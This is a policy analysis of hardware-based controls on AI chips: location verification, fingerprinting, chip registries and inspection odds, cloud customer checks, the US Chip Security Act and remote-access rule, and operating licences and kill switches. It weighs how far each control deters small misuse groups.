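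The servers themselves are cheap. IAPS expects that a few dozen would be enough to enforce export controls worldwide, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The top of that range, $12.5 million a year, would buy only about 500 H100s.

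### Keys and decoys

The delay locates the key, not the chip. If an operator copies the key, a decoy near the server can give correct answers on time while the real chip works in another country. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the system that protects its keys to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Operators always have that access, and they might be able to extract the key with specialised laboratory equipment.

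The attack would still be laborious, because every chip has its own key. Someone who wanted to move 1,000 chips unnoticed would have to repeat it 1,000 times, and would probably ruin some of the chips. A state could hire specialists to do this, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which failed at basic laboratory work, might not manage it however much it spent.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and this slightly affects the timing of their parts. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter, over many rounds. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the record of that order is the chip's fingerprint.

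If a chip always produced the same fingerprint, an operator could save it and send it again later. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, and changing the seed changes the details of the race and thus the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and store the fingerprints. The server could then pick an unused seed for each check and compare the chip's fingerprint with the stored one.

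Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. They stored eight of the ten runs and used the other two as checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two checks raised this to 100%.

This result is promising, but the test was small. The program had to pick the right chip from 24 already on file, whereas a verifier would deal with hundreds of thousands of chips and would also have to recognise an impostor. Tee and Happel do not yet know whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes of temperature. They also have not shown that an operator couldn't simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

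The program's long running time also makes a chip's location hard to verify. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while moving a chip 1,000 km away adds only 10 ms to the round trip. An operator who found a way to run the program 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to move the chip 2,900 km and still answer on time. Tee and Happel recognise this danger. To place a chip within 100 km, a verifier would need to predict the running time to the nearest millisecond.

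Storing enough fingerprints would also take time. Eight runs for each of 1,000 seeds would occupy a chip for about six and a half hours, and a verifier who checked once a day would use up the seeds in less than three years. No fingerprints are on file for chips that manufacturers have already sold, so somebody would have to visit those chips to record them.

### What an alarm is worth

IAPS groups potential cheats by how much they fear discovery. It expects even an imperfect check to deter ordinary companies, and probably also covert cheats such as shell companies, which would struggle to keep a false location consistent. Its hardest category is openly hostile actors, such as rogue states, that have large resources and are "indifferent" to discovery. Against them, IAPS claims only that the check would make an illegal cluster more expensive to run and occasionally expose one.

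That is a much weaker claim than the July 2026 post needs, because it makes location verification mainly another way to raise costs.

An actor who doesn't fear discovery has no need to fake a chip's location. They can let the chip stop answering the verifier and continue training, because a chip can compute without contacting a server. The verifier learns that something is wrong and where the chip last answered, but not where it is now.

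Whether a location result helps depends on who can act on it. In a country with cooperative police, a search might follow within days. The 10^24 FLOP run in the earlier example takes 29 days on 1,000 H100s, so a search could interrupt it. If a hostile government has the chips, nobody can search the building, but officials can still punish the dealer and stop further deliveries. IAPS also suggests disabling or slowing such chips remotely, which would require a mechanism separate from location verification.

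Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. Many of those would be brief or would involve other parts of the machine, but a verifier still could not send an inspector to check every chip that stopped responding, so it would need a reliable record of which chips had broken down or changed hands.

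A bigger weakness is that a location check doesn't show how a chip is used. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and purpose as needing separate checks. Aum would have passed a location check easily, because it was a legal organisation with its own buildings in Japan, a country that can buy advanced chips. A group that rents chips in an approved data centre would also pass.

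Renting already happens on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese users can remotely access almost a million H100-equivalents in data centres outside China, mainly in Southeast Asia. Those chips could all be where their owners say they are, and so pass a location check.

Location checks might still hinder misuse actors by deterring illegal resale, the indirect benefit Aarne and Petrie expect from verification. The 1,000 chips in the example are less than 1% of the estimated number smuggled in 2024, so a small buyer can easily get them through a trade that exists to serve much larger buyers. If that trade shrank, the small buyer could lose its supply. Deterring resale would affect only people who cannot buy or rent chips legally.

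### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that can locate its chips. The company demonstrated an early version privately in 2025. According to an Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the tool estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, much as IAPS had proposed.

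Customers install Nvidia's monitoring software on their own machines. Nvidia says in a technical post that the software reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, sends them to an online service, and cannot change any settings. Its main purpose is to help data centres find faults. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off, and doubts that an optional tool would do much against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

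Nvidia has since made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

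Nvidia's announcement left out many details that would determine how well the requirement works. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would check locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company named no penalty for refusing.

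Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of those in use. Zakaria estimates American computing power alone at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. Even if every chip in the programme had the computing power of three H100s, the total would be about 1% of that.

### Older chips and other makers

The tool also gives weaker assurance for older chips. On newer ones it offers attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its firmware and settings, and Nvidia checks the report against expected values.

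| Chips | Can Fleet Intelligence monitor them? | Does it offer attestation? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin and Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200) | Yes | No |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) and older | No | No |
| Other makers' chips | No | No |

The H100's gap in location verification may not be permanent. The outlet Transformer mentions a demonstration of location checks on H100s, and James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told the outlet that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. But adding the function requires an update, and someone hiding a chip has no reason to install it.

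A patient actor can get around location verification by using old chips. An A100 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, so a run that needs 1,000 H100s would need roughly 3,200 A100s. Using about three times as many chip-hours would not stop a determined group. The penalty will grow as newer chips get faster and old ones wear out, but that will take years.

Other countries' chips are a more lasting problem. Zakaria estimates that China has Chinese-designed chips equivalent to around a million H100s. An American law cannot make their manufacturers add a location check, and the Chinese government is suspicious of the idea. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. A location scheme that both countries accepted would probably need servers that neither controlled alone.

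### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn some of these voluntary measures into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that their chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard.

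The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text and says that timed location checks are only one of about four options, so the department could choose audits of the buyer's site instead. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could also accept companies' existing security practices and waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

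The bill doesn't provide a way to stop a diverted chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). The rule Rehman quotes also doesn't cover chips that stay inside the United States, so it would not apply to a group training a model in an American data centre.

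The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, after minimal changes. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia took a different view in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Foster recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia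 did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia now requires some customers to use a similar tool, so it is hard to argue that the measures may be infeasible. It is fairer to object that they are untested, at least against determined cheats. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill but acknowledges that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It says the checks would mainly deter large projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. A misuse actor may need far fewer chips, so the checks may be less of a deterrent.

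Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. They recommend supporting the automatic checks with a small number of inspections.

Even a few inspections can add a lot to remote location checks, because an inspector looking for a chip will find it missing even if a decoy has fooled a distant server. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 10% of the chips at a large site. An inspector who checks 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only 1%, the chance falls to 26%, so an inspector could easily miss the removal in a single visit.

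These odds also depend on whether the audits are unannounced. The committee asks only for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that operators who know when the auditors are coming can remove the evidence first.

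## Registries of chips, owners and renters

An inspector who counts 990 chips in a data centre cannot tell whether any are missing without a list of the chips that should be there. A chip registry is such a list for a whole country or the world. It gives each chip a unique identity and records its owner, location, transfers and disposal. A registry might restrain people who ignore cost, because even a rich buyer needs a seller, and the seller would have to account for every chip.

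### From the factory to the scrapyard

Shavit describes how to build such a list, which he calls a chip-owner directory. Monitors first count the chips as they come off the factory production line. Other firms then cut up and package the silicon, and the last recorded holder is responsible for any that goes missing. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the directory links its serial number to that buyer, who must report any later sale or breakdown.

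Inspectors test the record by choosing chips at random and either visiting them or having the owner send them to a neutral site. A secretive owner may prefer the neutral site because it keeps inspectors out of the building. Inspectors check each chip's serial number, which is often burned in, to confirm that the owner still has the one on record. They also look for signs of tampering.

Fist and Grunewald proposed a registry the same year, in a report on chip smuggling to China for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. As Rahman summarises it, owners would have to report the chips they hold, transfer or decommission. Registries have since become standard in proposals for controlling AI by treaty. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations.

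Registering new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes most advanced chips and dominates the packaging they need. Only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips use, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip, or halt production if tracking failed. They think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

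No government runs a complete registry yet, but some are starting to collect parts of the information one would contain. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### How many chips inspectors must check

If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is

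1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95% chance of noticing the loss. That holds for a registry of any size, which suits a verifier worried about large diversions. But a misuse actor needs a certain number of chips, which may be a tiny share of the world's stock. The table shows how many checks a verifier would need for a 95% chance of noticing a loss from a stock of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. The last column assumes, as Shavit does, that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

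| Chips missing | Share of 20.2 million | Checks needed | Inspectors needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 | 1% | 300 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 60 |
| 16 | 0.00008% | 3.8 million | 3,800 |

Shavit notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. An agency of that size could find a loss of 1,000 chips within a year, but 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Finding the loss within a month would take about 700 inspectors. Finding 16 missing chips this way is impractical, because it would take about 3.4 million checks even if inspectors never checked the same chip twice.

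Dividing the search by owner doesn't reduce the work. If an owner of 100,000 chips has lost 1,000 of them, 300 checks will probably reveal the loss. But if the world's stock were divided among owners of that size, there would be about 200 of them, and inspectors who didn't know which one to suspect would have to make 300 checks at each, or 60,000 in all.

A tip-off helps much more. Suppose someone reports that a company has secretly sold 16 of its 1,000 chips. If the report is true, fewer than 200 random checks at that company would give inspectors a 95% chance of confirming it, and they could also count all 1,000. A registry is therefore more useful for checking a suspected small loss than for discovering one without a tip-off.

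Honest disposals make small losses still harder to spot. If owners scrapped just 1% of their chips each year, the registry would record about 200,000 disposals, and 16 false ones would be easy to overlook. Shavit suggests an investigation when one owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, but 16 would probably be too few to prompt one. A registry could require owners to hand in dead chips, at some expense to everyone.

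Spot checks can also catch chips that never left their declared site, if the chips keep the fingerprints of model weights that Shavit proposes. He estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors. The estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Smaller runs require more checks, so catching a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2.3 million a year.

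### Chips that are not on the list

Random checks cannot find a chip that nobody registered. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding existing hidden chips as one of three separate problems in enforcing an AI treaty, along with preventing misuse of monitored chips and bringing all new chips under monitoring. For each, they ask what happens as the facility needed for a violation gets smaller.

They expect monitoring and tracking to remain manageable, although enforcement costs rise as more actors become able to break the rules. Both apply to individual chips, so neither depends on finding a large cluster. If monitoring leaves doubts, the verifier can have power cut to the whole facility. Finding hidden chips fails first, because a smaller facility employs fewer people, uses less power and looks more like the buildings around it.

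Ownership records cover most of the existing stock of chips, but they miss a large number. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as the 1,000-chip run needs.

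Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the chips, although it was looking for just the largest facilities.

Satellites can help find large sites, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The table summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis for undisguised facilities.

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
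|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor units | Like any commercial building, or a 12-metre container |

The boundary at about 10 MW comes from a test of one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But sites are harder to find when operators disguise them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case.

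Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have such loads. A load of 100 kW is typical of a mid-size commercial customer, of which the United States has millions. An operator can also generate its own power.

These limits matter for the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, because about 330 H100s at 40% of their rated speed could complete such a run in 90 days. They would draw about 330 kW, far below the level that satellites can reliably detect.

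If governments track new chips successfully, the hidden stock could no longer grow and would slowly become obsolete, so the problem should shrink with time, but it will not disappear soon. Rahman points out that recent methods can combine different chip types in one training run, so an evader could add old unregistered chips to newer registered ones and exceed a threshold without the regulator noticing. Gaming cards are a further gap because Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves them out.

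### Informers, memory limits and surprise inspections

Other measures can make up for some of what a registry misses. Rahman rated how well six of them would work against developers who spread a training run over many small sites, based on his own judgement rather than measurements.

| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
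| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Whistleblower programmes reward people who report violations and protect them from retaliation. Rahman takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend them to illegal training. Such a programme needs no new hardware, so it could cover chips already in use. It would be less effective against a foreign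 state, because the state's employees are hard for another country's programme to reach.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 a year at their nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Evidence from one site might expose the rest of a distributed operation. But some recent methods let training continue after a site is lost, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

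The draft treaty uses only a cluster's speed to decide whether it must be registered. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so they can train a much larger model without having to be registered. To close this gap, Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50%. The memory threshold is therefore another cost penalty, and a modest one, though more sites also mean more people who might reveal the project.

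Rahman's high ratings against non-state actors seem too optimistic for small training runs. He assumes a well-resourced developer with hundreds or thousands of sites that people have to equip and maintain. But in his own simulation, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites with 16 H100s each, about $1.6 million of hardware in total, and up to two years. Both sites would stay within the memory threshold. A handful of loyal people could probably maintain them, and 32 chips missing from a registry would not stand out.

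Informants could still expose a small group. A defector helped inspectors uncover Iraq's uranium programme, and even a few people may struggle to keep a secret for two years. The group must also get its 32 chips from someone, and a registry would make a dealer who falsified the record easier to identify later. But the chance that somebody talks depends on the people involved, so nobody can estimate it reliably.

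### People who rent their chips

A registry of chip owners does not list people who rent chips. The nearest equivalent for renters is the cloud company's record of its customers. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, and proposals for "know your customer" rules would make them verify this information, as banks do.

One way round a limit on training is to divide a large run into smaller jobs, much as money launderers divide large payments. The customer could run the jobs one after another, or run them together on different accounts or with different cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to catch this in two steps:

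1. The cloud company measures each job's total operations, its speed, and the traffic between machines. A job that exceeds the threshold for any of these might be training.
2. The company adds up all such jobs by the same customer, including successive jobs and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone investigates.

Providers would share their records with one another or with a regulator to catch runs split between them, using code numbers in place of names. Seferis and Fist expect this to be practical because fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, and these companies already collect most of the data. They also argue that a customer can add other activity to hide training, but cannot remove the operations that training requires. The argument is reasonable, but they have not tested the method on real jobs.

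The method relies on recognising when two jobs belong to the same customer, so a group with several convincing identities could avoid it. It also relies on developers' impatience. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish within about 18 months, and regard a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have moved on. The July 2026 post rejects this assumption of impatience for misuse actors.

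Lower thresholds would catch slower runs but would also affect many more customers. To stop anyone from completing 10^24 FLOP in under three years, a cloud company would have to investigate every customer using more than about 27 H100s, assuming the chips run at 40% of their rated speed. Seferis and Fist accept frequent false alarms because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but far more companies and universities can afford 27 chips.

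They also acknowledge that the method fails if the separate jobs can train while exchanging almost no data, and that it does not address people who cheaply remove the safeguards from a public model. The fine-tuning job described earlier would cost $60 and finish in 30 hours, so no plausible threshold would single it out.

Identity checks would still record who ran the job, which could help police who already suspected the customer. But the checks are unlikely to raise suspicion on their own. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, could have rented chips under its real name.

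### The American rule on remote access

The United States now requires checks on some foreign renters under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Chinese companies could previously get around limits on buying advanced American chips by renting them in other countries.

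Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already serves them has 90 days to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

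Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed, added up across linked data centres. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported by The Vanguard USA. At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would complete 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days and 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months. A company could therefore exceed the draft treaty's limit without renting enough chips to trigger the American rule.

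The rule makes sellers responsible for finding out who will use their chips. They must ask whether people in the restricted countries own or control the data centre's customers and, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), keep records of the answers. Sellers cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to look, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a data centre refuses to give the information, the seller is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

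American officials had already used customer checks in a narrower way. Since January 2026, they have considered some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists identity checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.

The bureau gives the development of weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the November rule, but the rule applies according to where a customer has its headquarters, regardless of what the customer intends to do. It would not cover a sect based in Japan, however many chips the sect rented. Nor would it cover a group using an American data centre, because the rule concerns computing power abroad. It might cover a front company in an unrestricted country, since Katten notes that it also applies to customers who train models for restricted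 companies.

The useful effect of registries on most misuse actors may be indirect. Data centres that have to investigate their customers' owners may become less willing to rent large clusters to companies they know nothing about. The effect on someone who needs only a few chips is probably small.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not as of mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

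The government may also have been split over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale infers this from the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked data centres.

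## Kill switches and operating licences

A kill switch is any way to make a chip stop working without its holder's consent. It is the last of the three measures named in the July 2026 post. Registries, location checks and customer records give officials information about a chip but don't stop it from running.

### Commands and expiry dates

The simplest kill switch shuts a model down on command. In July 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed one for AI models. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million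 a day. At the rental price used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 70 times the draft treaty's limit. The order would also go to a company with an address and a business to lose, and a group training in secret has neither.

A switch inside the chip that relies on a remote "off" command has a similar weakness. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send that command to a chip at an unknown location if its holder has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet. A hidden cluster could easily be both shielded and disconnected, since training doesn't need the internet once the data are on site.

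An operating licence avoids this problem. It is a time-limited cryptographic permission, and the chip stops when the permission runs out. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The regulator only has to stop issuing licences, without finding the chip or sending it anything, so the holder gains nothing by disconnecting it.

### How an offline licence works

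Kulp and colleagues at RAND, who proposed Fixed Set, also proposed offline licensing in 2024. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much the chip has worked, and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when the licence runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a minimal version that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update.

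The regulator signs each licence with a private key. The chip holds only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The process has four steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it returns a small signed file that names the chip, has its own serial number, and states how many clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run.
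2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it has a new licence.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the serial number prevents anyone from using it twice. The chip doesn't have to go online, because the owner can request a licence by email and carry the file in by hand. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run an H100 continuously for about six days.

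An operating licence is a weaker control if it only slows an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. This multiplies the cost of computation by 100, which a patient actor might accept.

### What a diverted chip can still do

A stolen chip can use up whatever licence it already has. The most that a group of diverted chips can do is

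chips × speed × utilisation × licence period.

For 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation with fresh 30-day licences, this is

1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

A thief with 1,000 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^23 operations before a 7-day licence expired, which is about a quarter of a training run at the draft treaty's limit. A monthly licence would give the thief enough time to finish one such run.

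This limit does not depend on the model's value or on the actor's budget or deadline. An actor with a billion dollars and ten years gets no more work from 1,000 locked chips than anyone else, because neither money nor time produces a valid signature. This is the strongest argument for the post's conclusion, provided the lock holds.

However, an actor with money can still buy more chips. The table shows how many it would need to reach 10^24 FLOP before the licences lapse, and what they would cost at Rahman's price of $25,000 each.

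| Licence period | Most that 1,000 diverted H100s can do | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | Price of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10^24 FLOP | 980 | $24 million |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4,200 | $100 million |
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 29,000 | $730 million |

The same run costs $1.4 million on rented chips. Even a perfect lock therefore only multiplies the cost for a buyer who can keep finding freshly licensed chips, by about 17 with monthly licences and 75 with weekly ones. The buyer would also have to acquire thousands of chips without anyone noticing, and would be left with useless chips.

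In practice a thief might get much less. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off, and a smuggler normally has to switch it off to move it. Under the 2024 design, the thief could still use any spare licences stored with the chip. Petrie suggests that regulators ask owners for proof that they have used their old licences before issuing more, so that owners can't stockpile them.

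A bigger problem is that licences keep coming until the regulator learns that the chips are gone. A dishonest owner could keep applying for them and pass them on to the buyer. The limit then becomes

chips × speed × utilisation × (time until the regulator stops renewing + licence period).

If discovery takes 60 days, 1,000 H100s can do about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP with monthly licences and 2.3 × 10^24 with weekly ones. Shortening the licence therefore achieves little when discovery is slow. A regulator could instead refuse to renew the licence of any chip that fails a location check, which would give those checks a consequence they lack on their own.

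### Chips that enforce rules themselves

An ordinary licence switches the whole chip on or off, whatever work it is doing. FlexHEG, the secure processor that Aarne and Petrie discuss, could be more selective. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that seals the AI chip, its memory and the secure processor in one tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going in or out passes through the secure processor, which can block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

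The secure processor could enforce a limit on the total FLOP in a training run, or require a licence only for computations above a certain size. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on other chips with the same protection. Small jobs would need no permission, and the chip wouldn't have to send anyone information about its owner.

Petrie and colleagues argue that such chips would prevent violations, so regulators would depend less on detecting and punishing them. That matters most if a single violation could do irreparable harm or leave nobody able to punish it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, contend that exported chips would keep their safeguards wherever they went, so even a smuggled chip would block forbidden work. Such safeguards would not depend on having an operator who can be punished, as verification alone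 does.

The secure processor's software also needs updates, to fix flaws and change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip stop working if its owner doesn't install an update every three months or so. A group that stole 1,000 chips could not keep using them on an old version with a known weakness, though three months might be long enough to exploit it.

### Breaking the lock

Kill switches and operating licences work only if the chip's owner cannot bypass them. Most chip security protects an owner from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and no time limit. Petrie's firmware version is the weakest. It would probably stop cheap methods that work on thousands of chips at once, but Petrie acknowledges that it is vulnerable to physical attacks.

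Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of copies of a lock into the chip's circuits. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but necessary operation and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. Unlike a location check, the main version stores no secret key on the chip that an attacker could copy.

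The design mainly assumes that the adversary is a secret, non-governmental project with a budget of $1 billion, roughly the value of Aum Shinrikyo's assets. But its stated goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and a misuse actor may need far fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist could unlock one chip a day. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 40 years of work, 1,000 would take four years, and 16 would take about three weeks. An attack that is too slow and delicate to be useful to a large company can therefore still be useful to a small, patient group.

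Aarne and Petrie draw a similar distinction. Breaking a rule on AI development would require many compromised chips, but a few would be enough to break a rule on fine-tuning, and one might be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system.

Nobody has tested a finished lock of this kind, and the record of similar devices isn't encouraging. Baker and colleagues interviewed a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device built to protect cryptographic keys) they had obtained. Baker and colleagues also point out that improving a lock inside an AI chip can delay the whole chip, which gives manufacturers a reason to accept a weaker lock.

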